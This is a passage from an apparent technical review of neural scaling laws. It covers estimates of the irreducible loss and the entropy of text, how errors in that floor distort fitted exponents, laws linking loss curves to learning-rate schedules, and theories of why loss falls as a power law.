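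Ren and colleagues fitted a power law plus a floor to their upper bounds on entropy. The part that depends on context fell roughly as N to the power −0.52, close to Hilberg's −0.5, and the fitted floor was 1.39 bits. The floor is uncertain, as it is for loss curves. They noted that a curve without one would also fit reasonably well, and they could not rule out an entropy of zero.

Language models let researchers follow the curve to much longer contexts. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss per character of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. On text from the web, the loss was still falling at the longest contexts, though much more slowly than the short-context data would suggest. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests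 that the decline is a property of the text more than of any one model. On poetry, the loss seemed to reach a plateau.

Scheibner and colleagues supported the result for web text without using a language model. They counted how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance and found weak statistical dependence between characters thousands of places apart. These findings show that the floor for a model with a short context is too high for a model with a longer one, but not that the entropy eventually reaches zero. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the decline of entropy with context length to predict the exponent of the data curve.

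### Why floors from different studies don't match

E therefore depends on the context length, as well as on the corpus and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

The effect of the corpus is easiest to see with computer code. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a lower loss for code than for natural language across a broad range of model and data sizes, probably because code has strict syntax and many standard phrases. In a separate study with the same main title, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models with the same architecture on seven programming languages. C# had the lowest estimated irreducible loss and Python the highest, which they attribute to C#'s strict type system and Python's freer style.

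Artificial text shows the same dependence. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes models trained on text of increasing richness, all with the same vocabulary. The estimated floor was 5.40 nats per token for text in which each token depends only on the one before, 4.04 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, 3.81 for text generated by a two-layer transformer, and 3.18 for real web text. Richer text has a lower floor because the context gives more information about the next token.

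The same study gives a floor of 2.80 for the same web corpus in another experiment, where the models had a context of 100 tokens instead of the 50 used in the main experiments. The longer context probably explains much of the difference in the floor, but the experiments also differed in batch size, training settings and fitting method.

*LLMZip* (2023) removes most of the tokenizer's effect on the average loss by dividing the bits per token by the average number of characters per token. This conversion is only approximate for the Chinchilla fits. The original floor of 1.69 nats is 2.44 bits per token, or 0.49 to 0.61 bits per character at four to five characters per token, the range for the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested. The refit gives 0.52 to 0.66. Both ranges are near Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, but Shannon's texts had no capitals, digits or punctuation, so the agreement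 doesn't mean much.

Even after converting units, losses may not be comparable if the encoding discards information. Henighan and colleagues compressed the same images into either 256 or 1,024 codes. The estimated irreducible loss was 3.99 nats per code with 256 codes, or about 1,020 nats per image, and 3.07 nats per code with 1,024 codes, or about 3,140 nats per image. The longer encoding presumably keeps more detail, so there is more to predict. Text tokenizers normally keep all the information, so losses per character or byte are a fairer basis for comparison.

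### How an error in the floor changes the exponent

No training run reaches the irreducible loss, E, even for a single corpus, tokenizer and context length. Under the refit, reducing Chinchilla's data term from 0.075 to 0.001 nats would take about 130,000 times as much text, or 1.9 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Even then, the model would only be close to its saturation loss, so researchers have to extrapolate E from runs whose loss is still some way above it.

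An error in E changes the exponent in a predictable way. Suppose that the true data term is R and that someone sets the floor too low by an amount δ. They will then take R + δ for the data term. Since δ doesn't shrink, the apparent exponent at that point on the curve is

β · R/(R + δ)

If δ is as large as R, the estimated exponent is half its true value. If the floor is too high, δ is negative and the estimated exponent is too large. R shrinks as training continues, so the same error in the floor distorts the exponent more late in a run than early on.

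In the Chinchilla fits, for example, the irreducible loss E is 0.124 nats lower in the original than in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. At 10 billion tokens, which is within the range of the runs, the data term in the refit is 0.458 nats. Lowering E by 0.124 would reduce the apparent exponent there from 0.366 to 0.29, almost exactly the 0.285 of the original fit. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the same change would reduce it to 0.14. Much of the difference between the two published exponents therefore follows from the difference in E, so they aren't independent findings about how fast models learn.

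Leaving out the floor entirely has a larger effect. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov fitted loss against model size for six open models from the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. When they fitted a pure power law, without a constant offset for the floor, the exponent was too low by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error was almost ten times as large as with the offset.

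This refit estimates the exponent for model size, not β, and its offset is the loss that an unlimited model would reach on 300 billion tokens. Six points are also few for fitting three constants, and a formula with three constants will nearly always fit better than one with two. But the error is in the direction that the formula above predicts. The team expects the same problem with the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language models, because that fit also had no offset.

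Subtracting E and looking for a straight line on logarithmic axes doesn't solve the problem. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that this requires an extremely accurate value of E, especially at the far end of the curve, and that researchers usually don't have one until they have found the best fit.

They also fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, giving each size its own saturation loss and exponent. This cut the squared error to about a sixth of the three-term formula's. The exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41. Halving the data term takes ten times the data at an exponent of 0.3 and about three times at 0.6. Some of the improvement comes from having more constants, and the results depended noticeably on which part of the curve the researchers included.

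A dataset can also have both a higher floor and a larger exponent than others, which is harder to interpret. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Python had the highest floor and the largest exponents. Python may be less predictable and benefit more from additional data, as they conclude, but a fit that put its floor too high would produce the same combination. The estimated floors call for some caution because Java's and Rust's are about the same, yet models in another experiment in the study had losses of 0.7 to 0.9 on Java and about 0.4 on Rust.

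Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this ambiguity in four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the runs behind Llama 3. They fitted the three-term formula to each set with the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training budget, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

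Better fitting would remove part of this spread, because the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best one still differed by a factor of 75. In a simpler example with one variable, the near-best combinations of floor, coefficient and exponent form a long, curved region, along which all three constants change while the fitted curve stays close to the data.

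### Property of language or product of the formula

The view that E is a property of language has a sound mathematical basis. Once the source of the text, the tokenizer and the context length are fixed, the entropy is a definite number, and no predictor can achieve a lower average loss. Henighan and colleagues' two estimates of the irreducible loss for small images also match closely, which would be a strange coincidence if the irreducible loss were only an artefact of one fit.

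But natural language has no known source of this kind. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that its entropy has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generating process from which to calculate the probabilities. A corpus is a finite collection of text by many writers, and most long passages in it occur only once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* similarly notes that one can't determine from the corpus alone how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is excess. Finding out would require humans. For example, one could ask many people to continue the same passage, but the result would depend on which people one asked.

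The average uncertainty in a model's predictions can match its actual loss even when the model could still learn more from the data. Scheibner and colleagues found a close match at long contexts for three of their four models. A perfect model would show this match, but so would a model that used only a little of the context and gave accurate probabilities based on that part.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also provides direct evidence that a fit can produce a floor where none should exist. The paper covers networks that compress a language model's internal signals and then reconstruct them. A large enough network of this type could reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected a floor of zero, but their power laws fitted substantially worse without a positive constant.

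They don't fully understand why, but they suspect that the signals contain a mixture of more and less structured parts, and that the error on the less structured parts falls much more slowly with size. In a test on pure random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for signals from a small language model. Something similar could happen with text. If 0.2 nats of a model's loss shrank with an exponent of 0.04, a hundredfold increase in scale would remove only 0.03 nats. A curve fitted over that range would include most of the 0.2 nats in the irreducible loss, although all of it was reducible.

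Long-range structure in text could plausibly be such a slow component. When Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through training, its loss at short contexts soon approached its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. Fits to short runs might therefore overestimate the entropy.

E is best read as an estimate of a real quantity, but the estimate also contains whatever the chosen formula can't distinguish from a constant. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by repeating its analysis with different floors. Extrapolating from publicly released models gives a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for a context of 512 bytes. The lowest loss that any of its reference models achieved is 0.638, from Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. Provided the model had not memorised the test text, 0.638 is an upper limit on the entropy that doesn't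 depend on any fitted curve. There is no equally firm lower limit, so the true floor could be well below 0.593.

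## The loss curve within one training run

The Chinchilla fits use only the final loss from each run. The loss curve during training depends on both the learning rate and the amount of text. On logarithmic axes, it usually bends even after the correct loss floor is subtracted. Formulas that include the learning rate can predict the whole curve to within about 0.01 nats on average. They also help distinguish a model that has stopped learning from one whose learning rate is still high.

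### How the learning rate bends the curve

Each batch is a small random sample of text, so the direction in which it moves the parameters is partly noise. At a high learning rate, the model learns quickly, but its parameters also overshoot and fluctuate, which raises the loss. Lowering the rate reduces these fluctuations, so the loss falls further than it would from the additional text alone.

A varying learning rate also makes the step count a poor measure of progress, since a step at a tenth of the rate moves the parameters only about a tenth as far. The problem is worst during warm-up, when the rate changes quickly and updates to the untrained model are large and erratic, so most studies start their fits after warm-up.

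The constant schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak after warm-up. Its loss curve comes closest to a power law plus a floor, because every step is also the end of a shorter run with the same schedule.

The cosine schedule starts lowering the rate straight after the warm-up:

η_t = η_max · [(1 + ρ)/2 + (1 − ρ)/2 · cos(πt/T)]

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, η_max is the peak rate, T is the length of the run, and ρ is the final rate as a fraction of the peak, often 0.1. The learning rate falls gradually, so the loss curve has no sudden drop.

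The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds the learning rate constant after warmup, then lowers it during a cooldown, typically over the last 10% to 20% of steps. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the unusual loss curve that results. The loss stays above that of a run with a cosine schedule for most of training, then falls sharply during the cooldown and often ends lower.

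### A formula with two areas

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, describe the loss at every step s of a run with one formula:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

L₀, A, α and C are constants to fit (A and α are not the capacity constants of the three-term formula). S₁ is the area under the learning-rate curve, which is the summed learning rate τ:

S₁ = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_s

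S₂ measures how far the rate has come down, with a delay:

m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

Here m is a running total of recent cuts in the learning rate, and λ, usually between 0.99 and 0.999, sets how slowly each cut fades from it. With λ at 0.999, a single cut eventually adds 1,000 times its size to S₂, and half of that arrives within about 700 steps. Tissue and colleagues included the delay because, when they lowered the rate and then raised it again in tests, the loss kept falling for roughly 300 to 1,100 steps after the rate began to rise.

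For a model with 594 million parameters, a peak rate of 0.0002 and λ at 0.999, their fit is

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

After 20,000 steps at the peak rate, S₁ is 20,000 × 0.0002 = 4 and S₂ is zero, so the predicted loss is 2.828. If the rate instead stays at its peak for 16,000 steps and falls linearly to zero over the last 4,000, S₁ ends at 3.6, which raises the loss by 0.012 nats, but S₂ reaches 0.151, which lowers it by 0.062. The predicted loss is then 2.778. A run at the constant peak rate would need almost 34,000 steps to reach the same loss.

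The same calculation for longer runs and for a cosine schedule that ends at zero gives these values:

| Steps | Schedule | S₁ | S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Constant | 4.0 | 0 | 2.828 |
| 20,000 | Cosine | 2.0 | 0.198 | 2.840 |
| 20,000 | WSD, last fifth | 3.6 | 0.151 | 2.778 |
| 60,000 | Constant | 12.0 | 0 | 2.737 |
| 60,000 | Cosine | 6.0 | 0.200 | 2.706 |
| 60,000 | WSD, last fifth | 10.8 | 0.183 | 2.669 |

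The cosine schedule halves S₁ compared with a constant learning rate. This raises the loss more in a short run, where S₁ is small and the power law is still steep. Tissue and colleagues also saw constant runs beat cosine runs in some of their short experiments. WSD does well at both lengths because it keeps most of S₁ and gets most of the available S₂.

They fitted the constants to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, then predicted the loss in runs of 50,000 to 60,000 steps. The mean error was 0.15% for a constant rate, 0.24% for WSD, and 0.32% for a schedule that repeatedly lowers and raises the rate. At a loss of 2.7 nats, 0.24% is about 0.006 nats, well below the gaps between schedules in the lower half of the table.

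The formula also shows that the loss can fall below the floor of a constant-learning-rate curve. A run at a constant rate approaches L₀, here 2.628 nats. If the rate then fell to zero, S₂ could increase by at most 0.2, and the loss would approach about 2.546 nats. Treating L₀ as the saturation loss would therefore underestimate what the model can still gain by 0.08 nats.

### How quickly a cut in the rate takes effect

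In Tissue's law, the benefit of each cut in the learning rate approaches its maximum exponentially. With λ at 0.999, a cut produces 99% of its benefit within about 4,600 steps. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, tested this by cutting the rate once, from 0.0003 to 0.00009, after 8,000 steps. The loss fell about 0.09 nats further than in a constant-rate run with the same summed learning rate, but the last part of this extra drop came slowly. A power law fitted it well, while an exponential curve levelled off too early.

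Their multi-power law therefore gives every cut its own power-law response:

L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − B·Σ_k (η_(k−1) − η_k)·G_k

G_k = 1 − (1 + C·η_k^(−γ)·S_k)^(−β)

S₁ here includes the warm-up, and S_k is the sum of the learning rates from cut k onwards. G_k starts near zero and rises towards 1, so a cut's full effect depends on how much training follows it. The law has seven constants to fit. The symbols it shares with the three-term formula have different meanings.

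Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to two or three runs per model, then tested their predictions on other schedules, including WSD and runs three times as long. The multi-power law reduced the mean error from 0.0047 to 0.0039 nats for a model with 25 million parameters, from 0.0068 to 0.0038 for one with 100 million, and from 0.0071 to 0.0053 for one with 400 million. The final loss varied by about 0.001 between random seeds. These are modest gains over a formula that was already accurate, and the multi-power law gets less accurate in very long runs and at high peak learning rates.

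The difference between Tissue's law and the multi-power law matters more when designing a schedule. Minimising the loss predicted by Tissue's law gives a degenerate schedule, while the multi-power law gives a long constant stretch followed by a decay almost to zero. This schedule is much like WSD, although no WSD runs were used to fit the law. Models trained with it reached a final loss more than 0.02 nats lower than models trained with a cosine schedule.

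### Where the extra drop comes from

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a similar law instead of finding it by trial and error. They studied a simplified problem in which a model learns a weighted sum of fixed features, some of them much stronger than others. Up to constant factors,

excess loss ≈ capacity term + (1 + τ)^(−s) + accumulated noise

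The middle term is what the model would have left to learn if training had no noise. It depends on the summed learning rate τ, not on the order of high and low rates. The exponent s is larger for easier tasks.

The noise term depends on the order of the learning rates. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of the learning rate, divided by the batch size. That noise fades as a power law in the learning rate summed since then, so a higher rate also makes old noise fade in fewer steps. At a constant rate, the noise therefore settles at a floor proportional to the rate, not its square, where new noise balances the fading of old noise. When the rate comes down, less new noise arrives and the old noise fades, so the loss drops. But if the rate falls too soon, the summed learning rate τ grows slowly, so the model learns little and its old noise fades slowly. After some rearranging and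 approximation, the formula becomes nearly the same as the multi-power law.

To test the law on language models, Li and colleagues trained models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. They fitted the law to one run per model, using a schedule that cuts the learning rate sharply twice near the end. The fitted law closely predicted the same models' loss curves under cosine and WSD schedules.

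The theory also implies that a learning-rate schedule can change the exponent of the data curve. In one simplified test problem, where s is 0.5, the excess loss of a very large model falls as D^(−1/3) with the best constant rate for each amount of data, so halving it takes eight times the data. With WSD it falls as D^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) concludes more generally that a scaling exponent is not a fixed property of a model and its data. It is unclear how far this applies to real text, and Tissue's law, which uses the same exponent for every schedule, fits language models well.

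All three formulas leave out the size of the parameters. If the parameters grow during training, the same learning rate changes them by a smaller fraction. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divided the learning rate by the overall size (the norm) of the parameters to get an effective learning rate. They paired runs with very different learning rates but the same effective rate at every step. In 26 such comparisons, on models with up to a billion parameters, the loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025 nats. In one of those models, changing only the random seed made a difference of 0.011 to 0.016 nats.

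This limits how well a law fitted to some runs can predict others. Liu and colleagues fitted the functional scaling law to one set of runs and used it to predict runs that held the size of the parameters fixed. The prediction error was 12.9 times larger with the ordinary learning rate than with the effective one. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small language model trained on a tight budget, similarly adapts the multi-power law to the effective rate.

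### One curve for many model sizes

Learning-rate schedules deform the curves of small and large models in much the same way. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict tokens in small images or moves in chess games. Each model trained for roughly the length that gives the lowest loss for its compute. They then rescaled each curve:

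ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E) / (L(1) − E)

Here x is the fraction of the run completed, and E is the estimated irreducible loss. The rescaled curves of all the models nearly coincided. Simpler networks on an artificial task gave the same result.

For a constant learning rate, the three-term formula explains why. At the compute-optimal length, the capacity and data terms stay in the fixed ratio β to α whatever the size of the model. Model size then cancels out of the rescaled curve:

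ℓ(x) = (α·x^(−β) + β) / (α + β)

If α and β are both 1/3, every model's reducible loss is 1.5 times its final value after an eighth of the run. It then falls by a third over the rest of the run.

With a constant learning rate, the rescaled loss curves of different model sizes differed about as much as runs of the same model with different random seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero, the curves differed less than those runs did, in some cases for the whole second half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. The curves match so closely partly because of the rescaling, which divides each curve by its own final value, so all the curves must meet at the end. The division also cancels any random variation that lasts until the end of the run. Only the noise that enters between a given point and the end remains, and a falling learning rate makes that noise small.

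The match between the loss curves is sensitive to errors in how training length is scaled with model size. In the chess experiments, the best training length grew as model size to the power 1.02. Using an exponent of 1.2 instead made the final losses only slightly worse, but the curves no longer coincided.

These models were tiny, and none was trained on ordinary text. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves coincided when the models had the same schedule, number of tokens per parameter and optimiser timescale, which is the share of the run over which the parameters effectively average their updates. Meta's Llama 2 models differ in tokens per parameter and timescale, so their curves don't coincide. During one 1.8-billion-parameter run, a departure from the common curve revealed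 a numerical fault well before the loss began to rise.

When rescaling the loss curves, Qiu and colleagues got the best match by subtracting the estimated irreducible loss, E, whereas Bergsma and colleagues got theirs without subtracting anything. A good match is therefore not an independent measurement of E.

Bergsma and colleagues also found that with more tokens per parameter, the loss falls earlier in the run and then stays nearly flat for longer. A long, flat tail is therefore normal for small models trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter.

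### What a flat stretch means

Meta's developers wrote that the Llama 2 loss curves showed no sign of saturation, but Bergsma and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to recognise saturation. A flat stretch at a high learning rate is weak evidence of saturation, because some of the model's progress appears in the loss only after the learning rate falls.

Wen and colleagues picture the loss as a landscape in which a river runs along the bottom of a steep valley. Movement downstream is lasting progress. At a high learning rate, the model moves downstream quickly but bounces between the valley's sides, and its height above the river adds to the loss. The cooldown reduces this added loss by letting the model settle near the river.

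They tested this picture by blending the parameters of two saved copies of a model in different proportions. Between two copies from the constant phase, the loss fell and then rose, as it would if the copies lay on opposite slopes of a valley. Between two copies from the cooldown, the loss declined smoothly. Parameter averaging also works as a substitute for the cooldown, which supports the same picture.

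Full training runs provide similar evidence. Wen and colleagues trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in single runs with cooldowns at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, returning to a high learning rate after each of the first two. The results were comparable to those of separate runs with cosine schedules tuned for each length. The models therefore kept learning at the high rate, even while the loss fell only slowly.

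Small reductions in loss matter late in training. In Tissue and colleagues' runs of 10,000 to 40,000 steps, a cooldown over the last tenth lowered the final loss by roughly 0.03 to 0.05 nats. According to their fit, the loss at a constant learning rate falls by only 0.012 nats between steps 50,000 and 60,000, although the model reads another 40 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues measured differences of about that size between seeds, so an unsmoothed plot could easily look flat.

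In all these formulas, however, the noise at a constant learning rate adds a roughly constant amount to the loss, so the visible curve falls about as fast as the underlying one. For the model in the worked example, Tissue's formula predicts that 4,000-step cooldowns started at steps 50,000 and 60,000 would end with losses 0.011 nats apart, almost the same as the visible gain of 0.012 nats between those steps. A high learning rate therefore hides the level of the underlying loss much more than the speed at which it is falling. If a smoothed curve stayed completely flat for a long time, underlying progress would have nearly stopped too, unless the noise grew as fast as the model improved.

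Some of the drop in loss during a cooldown comes from new learning rather than from earlier learning. In a toy model that predicts each token from the one before, Wen and colleagues found that the constant phase mainly teaches the model near-certain continuations, while the cooldown improves its probabilities where several continuations are plausible. Much of this improvement depends on the learning rate staying low, and the loss rises again when the rate goes back up.

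Comparing two cooldowns is therefore a better test than looking at the slope. Developers can save the model at two points in the flat stretch, cool both copies down in the same way, and measure their loss on the same held-out text. If the later copy's loss is lower by more than the variation between seeds, the model was still learning.

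## Why the loss falls as a power law

Comparing two cooldowns can show that a model is still learning, but not why its learning slows down as a power law. One kind of explanation is that the power law comes from the data, because text contains a few common patterns and a huge number of rare ones, which take longest to learn. The other kind is that it comes from the network, because the way a language model computes probabilities makes the last part of the loss slow to remove, whatever the text is like. The two explanations imply different things about what a well-trained model still has to learn.

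### How exponential curves add up to a power law

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, describes a very simple learner that produces a power law. The data consists of items, such as words, and each item has one correct label. Item i turns up with probability p_i. The learner memorises every item it sees, so it makes errors only on items it has never seen. The chance of missing item i in t examples is (1 − p_i)^t, so the expected error on the next example is

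error(t) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^t ≈ Σ p_i e^(−p_i t)

Each term falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the item's frequency. If there are m equally common items, all the terms fall at the same rate, so the total also falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−t/m).

Unequal frequencies change the shape. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant. Word frequencies roughly follow a relation of this kind, known as Zipf's law. The power law then follows in three steps:

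1. After t examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies well above 1/t and missed those with frequencies well below it. The boundary is at the rank i* where the frequency equals 1/t, so i* grows as t^(1/(1+a)).
2. The remaining error is roughly the combined frequency of all items beyond the boundary. Adding up i^−(1+a) from i* onwards gives a total proportional to i*^(−a).
3. Putting the first result into the second gives an error proportional to t^(−a/(1+a)).

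With a = 1, for example, the boundary is at about item 8 after 100 examples, and the error is about 7%. After 10,000 examples, the boundary is at about item 78, and the error is about 0.7%. Using 100 times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 10, so the exponent is 1/2.

| Frequency of the i-th item | Exponent of the learning curve | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
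| i^−1.1 | 0.09 | about 2,000 times |
| i^−1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| i^−2 | 0.50 | 4 times |

To match the data exponent of 0.366 in the refit of the Chinchilla runs, the frequency of the i-th most common item would have to fall as i^−1.58. After t examples, progress comes mainly from items that turn up about once in t examples, because the more common ones are already learned and the less common ones rarely appear.

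Hutter also found that some power law is hard to avoid when there are infinitely many items. Even if frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/t. But large networks typically have smaller exponents, below 1/2, and Hutter conjectured that such exponents require data of unlimited complexity, which no model with a fixed number of parameters could fully capture.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same exponent from a general model of experience and notes that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had found it independently. The model also allows for forgetting. If a learner masters a situation with probability w when it comes up, and forgets a mastered one with probability u, its mastery levels off at w/(w + u). Forgetting can therefore produce a floor in the error even when the data is perfectly predictable.

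### The law of practice in psychology

When people practise a task, their average response time also falls roughly as a power law in the number of trials. Psychologists have argued about this "law of practice" for decades. Critics say that each person improves exponentially and that the power law appears only when researchers average over people.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* proves that averaging can have this effect. Suppose that each learner's error falls as e^(−μt) and that the rate μ varies between learners according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape parameter a and a scale parameter b. The average error is then exactly

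(1 + bt)^(−a)

Only the gamma distribution gives exactly this function, but other distributions give similar ones. If the rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average soon approaches a curve proportional to 1/t. In simulations with 20 rounds of practice, every learner's curve was exponential, but a power law fitted the average better than an exponential did once the average included more than a few learners.

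Studies of individuals have not settled the shape of the underlying curve. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) used statistical methods that limit the effects of averaging, and its results favoured an exponential curve with a slow start in a clear majority of tasks. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves with 500 measurements each. A chain of several power laws fitted these curves better than a single one, and performance dropped briefly at each transition from one power law to the next.

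A single neural network's loss is an average over many different tokens, so studying one model at a time does not remove the averaging. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* makes the same point about a single student learning a list of foreign words that vary in difficulty.

### Skills learned one at a time

Hutter's learner only memorises. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. They call these skills quanta and assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the k-th most used skill helps predict a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+a).

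A model learns a skill after seeing a certain number of examples that use it. The loss on those examples then drops suddenly, but the average loss falls smoothly, again with exponent a/(1+a). The exponent is the same in single-pass training if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill comes up.

The theory also covers model size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to N, and the capacity term falls with exponent a. The two exponents of the three-term formula should therefore be related by

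β = α/(1 + α)

The Chinchilla refit does not support this prediction. Under the theory, the refit's α of 0.348 implies a β of 0.26, but the fitted β is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. A likely reason, given by Michaud and colleagues, is that larger networks learn more from the same data, whereas the theory treats size and data as separate limits.

The theory works well on an artificial task that meets its assumptions. Michaud and colleagues created 500 subtasks. In each one, the network receives a string of 100 bits and has to report whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. Other input bits indicate the subtask. With a at 0.4, the average loss fell roughly as predicted, with an exponent of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and steps. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each.

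The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens drops at one model size, but on most it falls at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, but they concede that learning may simply be gradual.

They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicted 1.08, based on a fit of loss against model size without a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues' refit includes a floor and nearly doubles the exponent for loss against model size, which would raise the prediction to about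 1.15. The measurement is compatible with the theory but too imprecise to support it strongly.

### Weak features instead of rare patterns

The kernel-spectrum account attributes the power law to weak features rather than rare patterns. It treats the network as a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the simplified problem that Li and colleagues used to explain learning-rate schedules. The error then splits into independent parts, and part i shrinks as e^(−2λ_i τ), where λ_i is the strength of feature i in the data and τ is the summed learning rate. The list of strengths is called the spectrum. Novikov shows that if the strengths fall as i^−(1+a), and each feature's share of the initial error is proportional to its strength, the power-law exponent is again a/(1+a). If each feature marks the presence of one pattern, its strength is the pattern's frequency, and the two accounts are the same.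 But a feature can also be weak because it varies little, even if it is present in every example. Novikov concludes that we cannot tell from the shape of a learning curve which mechanism produced it. The main objection to the kernel account is that language models learn new features during training instead of using fixed ones. They also minimise cross-entropy, whereas most kernel theories assume squared error.

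### More text reveals longer correlations

The shape of a learning curve depends on the structure of the data as well as on frequency. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with data generated by a hierarchy of hidden rules. The learning curve for such hierarchical data is S-shaped, because the learner has to detect correlations before it can work out the rules.

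In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use correlations to predict the data exponent for real text. They argue that more text lets a model use more distant context:

1. Tokens influence what comes later. A story that mentions a doctor, for example, is more likely to mention a hospital some sentences further on. The strength of such correlations falls with the distance n between two tokens, roughly as n^(−β′).
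2. A correlation is only detectable if it exceeds the random error in the token counts. With D tokens of text, this error is proportional to 1/√D. The longest distance at which the model can detect correlations, n*, therefore grows as D^(1/(2β′)).
3. As the context length n grows, the entropy of the next token falls towards its limit, and the remaining difference shrinks as n^(−γ).
4. A model that can use only n* tokens of context is left with an excess loss proportional to n*^(−γ). Substituting the result of step 2 gives D^(−γ/(2β′)).

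The predicted exponent is therefore γ/(2β′), and both γ and β′ can be measured. The assumption behind this is that a model quickly learns to use context within its current range well, so most of the remaining loss comes from context beyond that range.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β′ by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't measure γ by counting, because most long contexts occur only once, so they estimated it from the loss of trained models at each context length. Several types of model gave nearly the same γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text.

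| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Text | short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Wikipedia articles |
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β′ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times the text should make the usable context 3.7 times longer and cut the excess loss by about 35%.

To test this, the team trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from two datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. The loss fell at about the predicted rate on both. The measured exponent agreed with the prediction within the margin of error when the fit covered up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and all 8 points on the WikiText curve.

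A more detailed test looked at the loss separately for each context length n. The theory predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths will coincide if D is divided by n^(2β′) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ, and they very nearly did. On TinyStories, the match became visibly worse when β′ was outside its margin of error, although the curves for one type of model matched better with a lower value. The loss at contexts of up to 12 tokens also approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the assumption of quick learning requires.

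These tests cover only short distances. Even with the most text, the usable context reached a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first. If this theory holds for much longer training runs, the exponent could change partway through.

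### The one-third law

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace the power law to the last step of the network's calculation. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, y, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j)

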